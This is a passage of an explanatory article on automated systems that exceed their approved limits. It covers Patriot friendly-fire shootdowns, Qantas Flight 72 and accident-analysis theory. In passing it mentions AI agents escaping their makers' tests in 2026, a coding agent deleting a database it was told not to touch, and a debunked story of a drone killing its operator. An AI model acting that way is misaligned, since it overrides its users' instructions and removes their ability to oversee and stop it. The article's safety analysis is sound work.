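# When automated systems and AI act outside their limits: the consequences for the people and missions they are meant to protect

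## What it means for a system to act outside its limits

Automated systems now fly aircraft, drive cars, pick out targets for missiles and, most recently, write and run programs for users. People set limits on what each system may do. An autopilot may move the tail surfaces only so far, a driverless car must wait for a school bus that has stopped to let children off, and a missile battery may fire only at what its orders define as hostile. Sometimes a system acts outside its limits and harms the people or operation it was meant to serve. Recorded cases range from 2003, when Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in the Iraq war, to 2026, when AI agents broke out of the tests their makers had set them.

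A system's *sanctioned limits* are whatever its operator, certifier or commander has approved it to do, whether the approval is in code, a rulebook, a certificate or an instruction. A *deviation* is any action the system takes outside those limits, whatever the reason.

### Where limits come from

Some limits are written into software. A programmer sets a maximum angle or speed, and the machine stays below it unless another part of the code lets it go higher. Other limits are legal. Before an airliner carries passengers, a regulator must certify its design. The regulator's staff review the manufacturer's description of each function and approve the aircraft for stated uses, so the approval is reliable only if the description is accurate. Traffic law applies to a car whether a person or software drives it. Armed forces issue rules of engagement, which are orders stating when a unit may use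 force and against whom. An AI agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools that chooses its own steps and carries them out. Often, its limits are set only by a sentence its user typed. The agent's *scope* is the set of systems, data and actions that the operator has approved for a task.

These sources can disagree. A car's software may permit a manoeuvre that the law forbids, and a certificate may be based on an old description of a function that engineers have since strengthened. Orders can also contradict other orders. Nancy Leveson, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, gives the example of a helicopter brought down by friendly fire in the no-fly zone over Iraq in 1994. According to the official report, one event leading to the loss was that the helicopter pilots had not changed to the radio frequency required in the zone. An independent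 account found that the American commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from that rule because of a different safety concern. The pilots had therefore broken a limit set by the standing procedure while following their orders.

Judging whether a system stayed within its limits requires knowing what people approved it to do. That information has to be found in documents, orders and conversations, because the code determines only what the system will do.

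### Three forms of deviation

A system can follow its code correctly and still do the wrong thing because its picture of the world is wrong. In Leveson's account, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander this way when the descent software mistook sensor noise for contact with the ground and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Nobody had approved an engine shutdown in mid-air, yet the software met its requirements. Leveson thinks the same is true of most accidents that involve software. David Woods (2015), who studies how people and machines work together at Ohio State University, describes the pattern in a set of slides as automation that did the right thing for its model of the world when it was in a different world.

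A system can also have more authority than the people who approved it knew. *Authority* means how much a system may do on its own and how strongly it can act against a human's input. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, a flight-control function could push the nose down further than its assessors understood.

Or a system breaks an instruction, as when a coding agent deletes a database after its user has told it to change nothing.

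Real events can combine these forms. A function with undisclosed authority does the most damage when it is also acting on wrong information about its situation. The forms are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Better sensors and cross-checks help when a system has wrong information, but they do not stop an agent that has read a prohibition and gone ahead anyway. A technical barrier, such as withholding the database password, is more reliable against that agent than a more strongly worded prohibition.

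A system can act outside its limits without intending to. "Unauthorised" means only that an action lacked permission. A lorry that rolls into a closed street because its brake slipped is there without authorisation, though it has no motive. People still attribute motives to automated systems, and poor displays seem to encourage this. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions that airline pilots ask about their cockpit automation, including "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" It also quotes a half-joking definition of an agent as a program with an interface so obscure that the user has to think of it as a quirky but powerful person. The temptation is greater with language models because they produce text that reads like reasons. Whether such text reports anything like a motive is a hard question, but an agent that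 deletes a database it was not permitted to touch has acted outside its limits whatever the answer.

### Literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, challenged the view that a machine must always remain open to human interference because people made it. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He warned that machines work much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so a person may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished. People can still criticize the machine in theory, but by then it is too late for their criticism to matter.

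Wiener added that a person who could physically stop a machine may still lack the information he needs to know that he should. He compared this person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

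In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener compared automation to the magic of folk tales, which he called "singularly literal-minded". Such magic grants what a person asks for, regardless of what the person meant. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as a payment from the factory where their son has just died in an accident. Wiener thought a machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless someone had written survival into the definition of victory. He also said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-regulating car unless it had a handle that let him take over.

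Wiener's war-game machine has a badly stated goal, which is strictly a different fault from that of the Mars lander, which sensed its situation wrongly. Woods groups the two faults together, and credits Wiener's 1950 writing with the contrast between artificial agents, which are literal-minded and disconnected from the world, and people, who are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. In both cases the machine cannot detect that its instructions or data do not match what matters to the people around it. Language models fit this description less well because they can often infer the purpose of a loosely worded request.

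### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

Sidney Dekker and David Woods named the dangerous combination in the title of their 2024 paper, *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. "Wrong" means that the system acts properly for a world it is not in, as described above. The other two words go back to the work with airline pilots in the 1990s. Woods and Sarter drew on conversations, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, and wrote that pilots and instructors described parts of cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short".

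*Strong* is a matter of authority. The system can act without an immediately preceding command from the crew, and its actions have large effects.

A system is *silent* when it gives the people in charge little usable warning of what it is doing or is about to do, even though the information may well be on a display. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from *observability*, their term for the mental work needed to get meaning from the data. The small labels that show an autopilot's mode are available but barely observable; one pilot told them that changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it. Silence matters most when automation compensates for a growing fault, such as ice on one wing. The crew notice nothing until the system can barely correct for the fault, and then they take over late and unprepared.

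A system is *difficult to direct* when its users can see that it is going wrong but cannot influence it without taking over the whole task. Woods and Sarter compare this to a colleague whose only offer is "either you do it or I'll do it". The user then has to take over while the situation is getting worse, without the help the automation was meant to give.

They also found that pilots usually learned from the aircraft's behaviour, rather than from the displays, that the automation was doing something unexpected. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be too little time to recover.

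The same research found that these breakdowns occurred occasionally in normal flying, mostly without significant consequences, because skilled crews worked around the weaknesses of their equipment. Strong and silent automation therefore does not make an accident likely on any given flight, but it reduces the safety margin, which matters when something else also goes wrong.

### How investigators explain such events

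Accident reports traditionally describe a chain of events and identify one link as the root cause. Leveson argues that this choice has no objective basis. Investigators tend to pick a familiar kind of event, a departure from some standard, the first point in the backward search for which they know a cure, or a politically acceptable cause. They often settle on the last person to touch the controls, and Leveson cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's practical explanation that it is hard to continue tracing causes backward "through" a human being. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes the same pattern across aviation, industry, transport and medicine, where stakeholders blame erratic individuals for undermining a system that otherwise worked as designed.

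Many investigators look instead for *contributory factors*, conditions that made the accident possible or more likely without being its single cause. Woods and Sarter hold that a failure always has several contributors, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient". The accident would not have happened if any one of them had been missing, and none could have caused it alone. They add that moving the blame from the pilot to the designer or the manager is not progress. Rasmussen, whom Leveson quotes, is more doubtful that removing one factor achieves much, because in a plant that has drifted close to its margins, another trigger would very likely have set off the accident at another time.

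Leveson's own method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. It starts from *safety constraints*, statements of what must never be the case, such as that the power must never be on while the door to a high-voltage source is open. An accident means that the controls meant to enforce a constraint were inadequate. The controllers may be software, operators, managers or regulators, each level constraining the one below and needing feedback from it. A controller has to meet four conditions:

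- it has the right goal, including the safety constraint (the goal condition);
- it can affect what happens (the action condition);
- it has an accurate model of the thing it controls (the model condition);
- it gets the feedback needed to keep that model up to date (the observability condition).

In a hypothetical warehouse, driverless carts must never move in an aisle while a person is there. A light beam across the entrance to each aisle counts people in and out, and the software lets a cart enter when the count is zero. Two workers walk in side by side, and the beam counts one. When one of them leaves, the count drops to zero, and a cart drives in and breaks the other worker's ankle.

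With STAMP, an investigator asks about each condition instead of stopping at a root cause, such as the beam or the workers who ignored a notice telling staff to enter one at a time. The constraint was "no moving cart in an aisle with a person in it", but the software's goal was "no entry unless the count is zero", which is equivalent only while the count is right. The software's model of the aisle was wrong, nothing inside the aisle could correct it, and the supervisor's screen showed the same false count. The cart's brakes worked, but the injured worker had no stop button within reach. One level up, the warehouse had bought the beams when people worked the aisles alone. A manager later put workers in pairs to speed up picking, and nobody told the engineers. Leveson calls this *asynchronous evolution*, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. Retraining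 the two workers would not change any of these conditions.

Her full-length example is the loss of a Milstar military communications satellite in April 1999. Someone typed a filter constant into the launcher's flight software as -0.1992476 when it should have been -1.992476. The upper stage lost control of its attitude and left a satellite worth about $800 million in a useless orbit. The accident board attributed the failure to the whole process of developing, testing and checking the software, although the typing error is an obvious root cause. That process had let the error through even though signs of it appeared during launch preparations.

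STAMP's four broad conditions are easy to fit to an accident once the outcome is known, and the method does not specify how far up the hierarchy an analysis should go. Some of the arbitrariness that Leveson objects to in root causes therefore remains. She presents STAMP as one possible model among others. It is also little help to a court that must decide who pays, and Leveson writes that blame is a legal or moral concept, not an engineering one.

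### Four questions for each case

The ideas above reduce to four questions that one can put to any case.

What was the limit, and who set it? The answer may be several limits that conflict, or one that existed only in someone's understanding.

A system may cross a limit by acting on incorrect information about its situation, using authority that nobody had accounted for, or breaking an instruction.

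Harm includes deaths, injuries, lost spacecraft, lost data, and intrusions into the computers of people who had no part in the task.

Whether anyone could have stopped the system depends on the time and information that Wiener described, as well as the means of intervening. An *override* is an action by which a person takes control from the system, or the system takes it from a person. A *fallback action* is what designers have arranged for the system to do when something goes wrong, such as stopping, pulling over or retreating. For an AI agent, the equivalent is *safe stopping*, which means ending the task or asking a human when the agent cannot finish within its scope. Wiener saw early that fallbacks are useful against dangers the designers have understood but have very little value against those they have not recognised.

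The question about stopping also needs the most care, because hindsight makes a failure look easier to prevent than it was. Woods and Sarter point out that reviewers who know the outcome easily find places where a small change would have broken the sequence of events, and then wonder how the crew could have missed them. A fair answer has to rest on what the people present could have known in the seconds or months they had.

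### Two stories that are not evidence

People discussing machines that exceed their limits often mention HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills crew members in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). This fictional story may help someone imagine a failure, but it is not evidence of how, or how often, real systems fail.

Many people mistook the "rogue drone" story of 2023 for a report of a real test. At a summit of the Royal Aeronautical Society in Britain, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described an AI-controlled drone tasked with destroying surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, when its operator told it to hold off, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from its objective. After being trained not to do that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that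 an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the society added a notice to its website on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said that the service had conducted no such simulation.

Hamilton maintained that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. That may be a reasonable opinion about Wiener's machine that follows instructions literally, but no drone, simulated or real, is known to have done what Hamilton described. Full Fact found no evidence that the incident occurred as he first told it, though it could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners may have run.

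## The Patriot battery that shot down friendly aircraft, 2003

The Patriot missile system, unlike Hamilton's drone, has killed people on its own side. It is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. A radar tracks objects in the air, software classifies them as, for example, aircraft or ballistic missiles, and a crew in a van watches them as symbols on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aviators.

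A Patriot battery has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it holds its fire until an operator authorises a launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he reports that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the company had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users could accept a very high risk of error because they would need it only in a nuclear war. The Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace, where its software has more chances to mistake one object for another. The Army therefore first told Patriot units to leave automatic mode off. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage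 Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

An RAF board of inquiry investigated the British loss, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 am local time, it was at nearly 18,000 feet and its pilot had just begun to descend towards the base.

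A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado appeared on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and it was coming straight at them. The battery sent a signal asking the object to identify itself but got no reply. The object now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

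According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than ten seconds, but only in a passing remark about ballistic missiles. The board's figure is more reliable because the board had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The difference matters because the board thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. The computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have put the crew's own lives at risk if the warning was real.

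### Eight contributory factors

The board listed eight contributory factors, beginning with the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based these on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. But *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of the operator's role in air defence, points out that a system with narrow criteria may miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from a different angle.

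The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. The board found these rules too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had labelled as such a missile. It also criticised firing doctrine and training. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but the training concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms and the weapons Iraq actually had.

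Another factor was that the battery was "autonomous", which here means that the unit was working on its own, whatever mode its computer was in. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would have made it easier to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

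Two factors concerned identification friend or foe (IFF), the system by which an aircraft automatically answers a radio query with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted form, Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, possibly because the poor link to headquarters made them hard to obtain. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. Loading them might not have prevented it, because the Tornado's IFF had a fault, and if the system had lost all power, it could not have answered in either mode.

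That fault was the other IFF factor, because a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and some such failures might not show up in the cockpit.

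The last two factors were the airspace plan and the instructions to aircrew. The Tornado's crew followed the published heights and speeds for returning to base, but the planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries and their missiles' range. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

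US Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, gave a shorter explanation. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that its officials said a failure in the aircraft's transponder had caused the Patriot system to misidentify it. Of the eight factors, only this one lay in the British aircraft. A working transponder would have prevented the loss, but a short delay in firing probably would have too. Choosing one of them as the cause is the kind of arbitrary selection that Leveson objects to.

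### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any further launch. Hawley writes that they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of Central Command's investigators. One Patriot battery identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence command centre, whose staff also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and judged that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. Because their identifications agreed,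 the operators became "increasingly confident" that they were all tracking one real missile. Two Patriot missiles were soon fired, and White was killed.

Agreement among three posts is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Here the two batteries used the same kind of equipment, and the centre got its first warning from one of them, so whatever misled one post could easily have misled the others.

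Accounts of the launch differ. According to The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the centre's tactical director only told the batteries to prepare, with the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

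A third version comes from NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial and possibly altered copy of a news story. It quotes Central Command's summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that proper procedures for obtaining that status "were violated in the process". If the quotation is accurate, it fits Hawley's version better than the newspaper's, because putting a battery in launch status is different from ordering it to launch. But it does not establish that the computer fired without a further human command.

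The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, came closer to confirming this. In a passage that *Meaning-less Human Control* quotes, the panel called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", but it was describing how units used the system in general. The claim that the launch on 2 April was automatic therefore rests on Hawley, who had studied the Army's inquiry documents but was giving a personal account in 2017.

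Hawley also disagrees with Central Command about what the radar detected. He attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference, meaning no object was where the screen showed a missile. In his account, the interceptor's seeker then searched for a target and found White's aircraft nearby. Central Command's investigators concluded that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, and Hawley's own 2007 report describes the F/A-18 as misclassified. Better classification of aircraft would help if Central Command is right, but if Hawley's later account is right, the software also needed a way to reject tracks that didn't correspond to a real object.

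### Why nobody caught the errors

Major General Michael Vane commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school. In 2004 he asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn on what they called the Patriot Vigilance project, reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. US Patriot units had made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18% of the total, were against friendly aircraft.

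The team traced this record to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated one function after another without working out what would be left for the operators to do, or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers kept looking for technical solutions but never fully repaired the fault, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but no one tested whether they could.

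The Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews practised what the Army's inquiry called rote drills, and personnel managers often put inexperienced people in key posts. The inquiry concluded that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Psychologists call the result *automation bias* or over-trust, in which an operator relies on a machine more than its record justifies and stops checking its output. Ignoring a machine that is right can be just as deadly. *Meaning-less Human Control* contrasts the Patriot losses with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's instruments had shown the airliner's flight correctly, but the crew disregarded them. Simply telling operators to be more suspicious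 would therefore be a poor remedy. They need to know in which situations the machine is likely to be wrong, which the Patriot crews had never learned.

Hawley has a personal stake in this diagnosis. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about automated air defence, without success. After the war, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq. Hawley claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur, and says it is very weak at predicting when or how many.

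His explanation is also incomplete, because the training and culture he describes were common to the whole Patriot force, including the crews that correctly engaged nine missiles. It accounts better for why nobody caught the errors than for why the errors happened on those two occasions.

### How rare errors became 18% of engagements

It would be easy to read the 18% as meaning that the software was wrong about almost one object in five. An invented example shows why that does not follow. Suppose that Patriot radars follow 40,000 friendly tracks during a war and that the software wrongly classifies one in every 20,000 of them as a missile. The enemy fires nine missiles, and the software recognises them all. The expected number of false classifications is

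40,000 × 1/20,000 = 2.

Crews who fire at everything labelled as a missile will fire 11 times, and two of those engagements, or 18%, will be against friendly aircraft. The software in this example correctly identifies 99.995% of friendly tracks, but its missile reports are wrong this often because friendly aircraft so greatly outnumber missiles.

This is a *base-rate effect*. If *F* is the number of friendly tracks, *e* is the rate at which the system misclassifies them, and *M* is the number of real missiles, all of them detected, the expected share of engagements against friendly aircraft is roughly *Fe* / (*Fe* + *M*). With 90 enemy missiles instead of nine, the same software would produce a share of 2/92, or about 2%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth with nine missiles would produce about the same share.

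The real war was similar in size, with more than 41,000 coalition sorties according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. The number of tracks may differ from the number of sorties, though, because one flight may pass several batteries or none, and the error rate above is just one that reproduces the outcome. Two engagements out of 11 is also very little data. Treated as a random sample, it is compatible with an underlying share anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

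The arithmetic still helps explain over-trust. A crew that has watched the software label thousands of ordinary aircraft correctly has good reason to think it accurate, but has seen too few missile warnings to judge well how often they are true. IFF is meant to remove most false warnings, but it cannot do so for aircraft whose transponders have failed. Those aircraft will therefore be over-represented among the remaining false alarms.

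### Was this a deviation?

Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, and the RAF board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules for self-defence. The software had applied the criteria its programmers gave it. Judged by its written orders, the battery stayed within its limits.

But commanders had approved firing at enemy missiles, and the rules were an attempt to put that approval into words. Nobody had approved firing at an RAF aircraft, so the battery did act outside its sanctioned limits, as the Mars lander did when it shut off its engines above the surface. Judging the case by what commanders approved is more useful than judging it by the wording of the rules, because otherwise an armed force could eliminate deviations by writing looser rules. By this standard, a crew can keep to every rule while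 the system they are part of deviates, so calling the shootdown a deviation does not imply that the crew did anything wrong.

The cause of the F/A-18 shootdown is less clear-cut. If the quotation about violated procedures is genuine, people broke a rule before the missiles were launched. If Hawley is right about the launch, the tactical director had also lost sight of the battery's authority to fire in automatic mode, so his order to prepare became an order to fire. The standby arrangement, which commanders had introduced as a safeguard, contributed to this because it left the computer set to fire as soon as anyone made a launcher ready.

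### Blame

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case came closer to punishment. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand because the director had not terminated the engagement after launch. Operators can do this while a Patriot is in flight, and the board thought there had been enough evidence to justify it. Hawley calls that judgment an obvious example of hindsight bias.

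The short time available supports Hawley's argument. White's father said that, according to Navy officials, his son reported seeing the launches and tried to evade the missiles, which destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. This detail comes from the unofficial copy of the NBC story, so it needs caution. If it is right, the director had less than ten seconds to notice a launch he may not have intended and work out that three posts were all wrong about the target. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot in Vietnam, told reporters that he did not hold the young men responsible.

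In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish describes positions like the director's, in which people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. Her term compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology. *Meaning-less Human Control* makes a similar argument about air defence, where officials often attribute the loss of an airliner to "human error" and leave the automation unexamined.

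The Patriot cases only partly fit this description. The proposed reprimand fits, but no one was punished in the end, and the inquiries did examine the software, the rules and the training. The laboratory's explanation has the opposite weakness. It spreads responsibility over concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders across 25 years, which makes it hard to hold any of them to account. Some of the decisions were specific, however. Tests had revealed the misclassification problem, and someone had to decide that crews could go to war without being told about it.

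### What changed

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

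The commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The U.S. Army gave battalion command posts satellite radios for better contact with higher headquarters and improved the software that identifies and classifies objects.

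The Defense Science Board thought that commanders had given the Patriot too much autonomy and that this had probably contributed to the losses, SpaceNews reported. It recommended a "man-in-the-loop" approach, with training in confusing scenarios that contain surprises. Its members were also puzzled that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed poorly in many exercises and no one had permanently fixed it.

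Progress was slow. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software together with a larger command post, intended to replace the two people in a van who had been making the firing decisions. Hawley's team observed the test and found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The request to release the software mostly ignored these problems. By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, which Hawley thought was perhaps the most important change. Instructors were also teaching crews to question the computer's classifications and using cases like those of 2003. But training was not much longer than before, and similar errors still appeared in tests when events departed from the script.

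Friendly fire has continued since 2003. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Central Command that day called it "an apparent case of friendly fire" and reported that both aviators had ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The quoted part of the statement gives no cause. Friendly fire also brought down aircraft over Kuwait in 2026. Automation may have played a part in either event, but the findings from 2003 are not evidence that it did, because a failed radio, a poor airspace plan or a crew that disregards correct instruments can also cause friendly fire.

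## Qantas Flight 72: a protection system that pitched the aircraft down, 2008

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew, was flying from Singapore to Perth. It was cruising at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean in clear weather when its flight-control computers pushed the nose down hard enough to throw people against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, they pushed it down again. The computers could act without anyone's approval, unlike a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode, because they were designed partly to override pilots.

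The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which is independent of airlines and regulators, investigated for three years. Its report *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to a fault in one measuring unit and a gap in the software meant to filter out such faults.

### What envelope protection is for

In a fly-by-wire aircraft like the A330, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far each control surface should move and command hydraulic actuators to move it. Because every command passes through a computer, Airbus could program limits on what the aircraft would do. Engineers call this *flight-envelope protection*. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft flies safely.

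One of the limits concerns the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, but past that point the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls. A pilot who then pulls back on the stick makes the stall worse. The A330's protection therefore lowers the nose when the angle passes a threshold, whatever the pilot does with the stick. In the conditions of this flight, it could move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, by about 4°. A second function could add another 6° at high speed, where a swept-wing aircraft close to a stall tends to pitch up.

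A protection must override the pilot to prevent the pilot's mistakes, so pilots also cannot resist it when it acts on false data. Airbus designed the computers to reduce their own authority when they detect certain faults, which helps only if they detect the fault. They then switch from "normal law", with every protection active, to "alternate law", which lacks the stall protection, or to "direct law", in which the control surfaces simply follow the stick.

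### How the false readings passed the filter

Three identical air-data units, each with its own sensors, supply the flight computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, among its correct ones. Its processor was attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The highest false angle of attack, 50.6°, was altitude data labelled as angle of attack.

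For most measurements the computers used the middle of the three values, so that one faulty unit could do no harm. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two on the right can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and protected it with these checks:

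- If any sensor differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for over one second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 jumped away from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds and used that.
- At other times they limited how fast the average could change, so that a sudden jump had little effect.

After the 1.2 seconds, the computers took one new average without limiting its rate of change or comparing it with the third sensor. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest a manoeuvring aircraft could rely on an old value, so the software then had to take a current one. A single short spike would be over by then, but the software had no protection against a second one at that moment.

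The table shows how this could happen. The angles come from Airbus's simulation of the first pitch-down, as does the 0.4 seconds by which the second spike outlasts the holding period. The other times are invented.

| Seconds after first spike begins | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (average) |
| 0.0: first spike begins | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
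| 0.3: first spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.1: second spike begins | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2: holding period ends | 50.6° | 2.3° | (50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26° |
| 1.6: second spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

Neither spike lasts a full second, so the first check never rejects the unit. At 1.2 seconds the computers are using an angle of attack of 26°, which would be far into a stall, so they command the nose down. Even the limit on the rate of change does harm, because it makes the false value fade slowly after the spike ends.

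If the second spike had begun at 1.3 seconds, it would have started a new holding period and had no effect. The computers read the sensors 25 times a second, so only about one reading in 30 went unfiltered in each cycle. This fits the ATSB's finding that the filter stopped almost all of the many spikes on this flight.

Sensor 1 read 50.6°, and both functions acted together to move the elevators by 10°, close to the most they could do. A reading above about 58° would have caused a gentler pitch-down, because it would have brought the computed angle above 30°. Above that angle, the system drops to alternate law and loses the stall protection, leaving only the other function's 6° of elevator movement.

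### What the pilots could and could not do

The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the unit began to fail, and the captain took manual control. In the two minutes before the first pitch-down, brief stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, although the aircraft was near neither condition, and the speed and altitude on his display fluctuated. He decided the display was unreliable and flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display.

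His diagnosis was sound, but all three units were still sending data to the flight computers. A button on the overhead panel would have switched off the air-data part of unit 1. The crew had no reason to press it, because the only fault message about the unit concerned its other part, which tracks the aircraft's position and motion. No message at this stage suggested a problem with the flight controls. Despite the many alarms, the system was "silent" in Woods and Sarter's sense, because the crew had no usable warning of what it was about to do.

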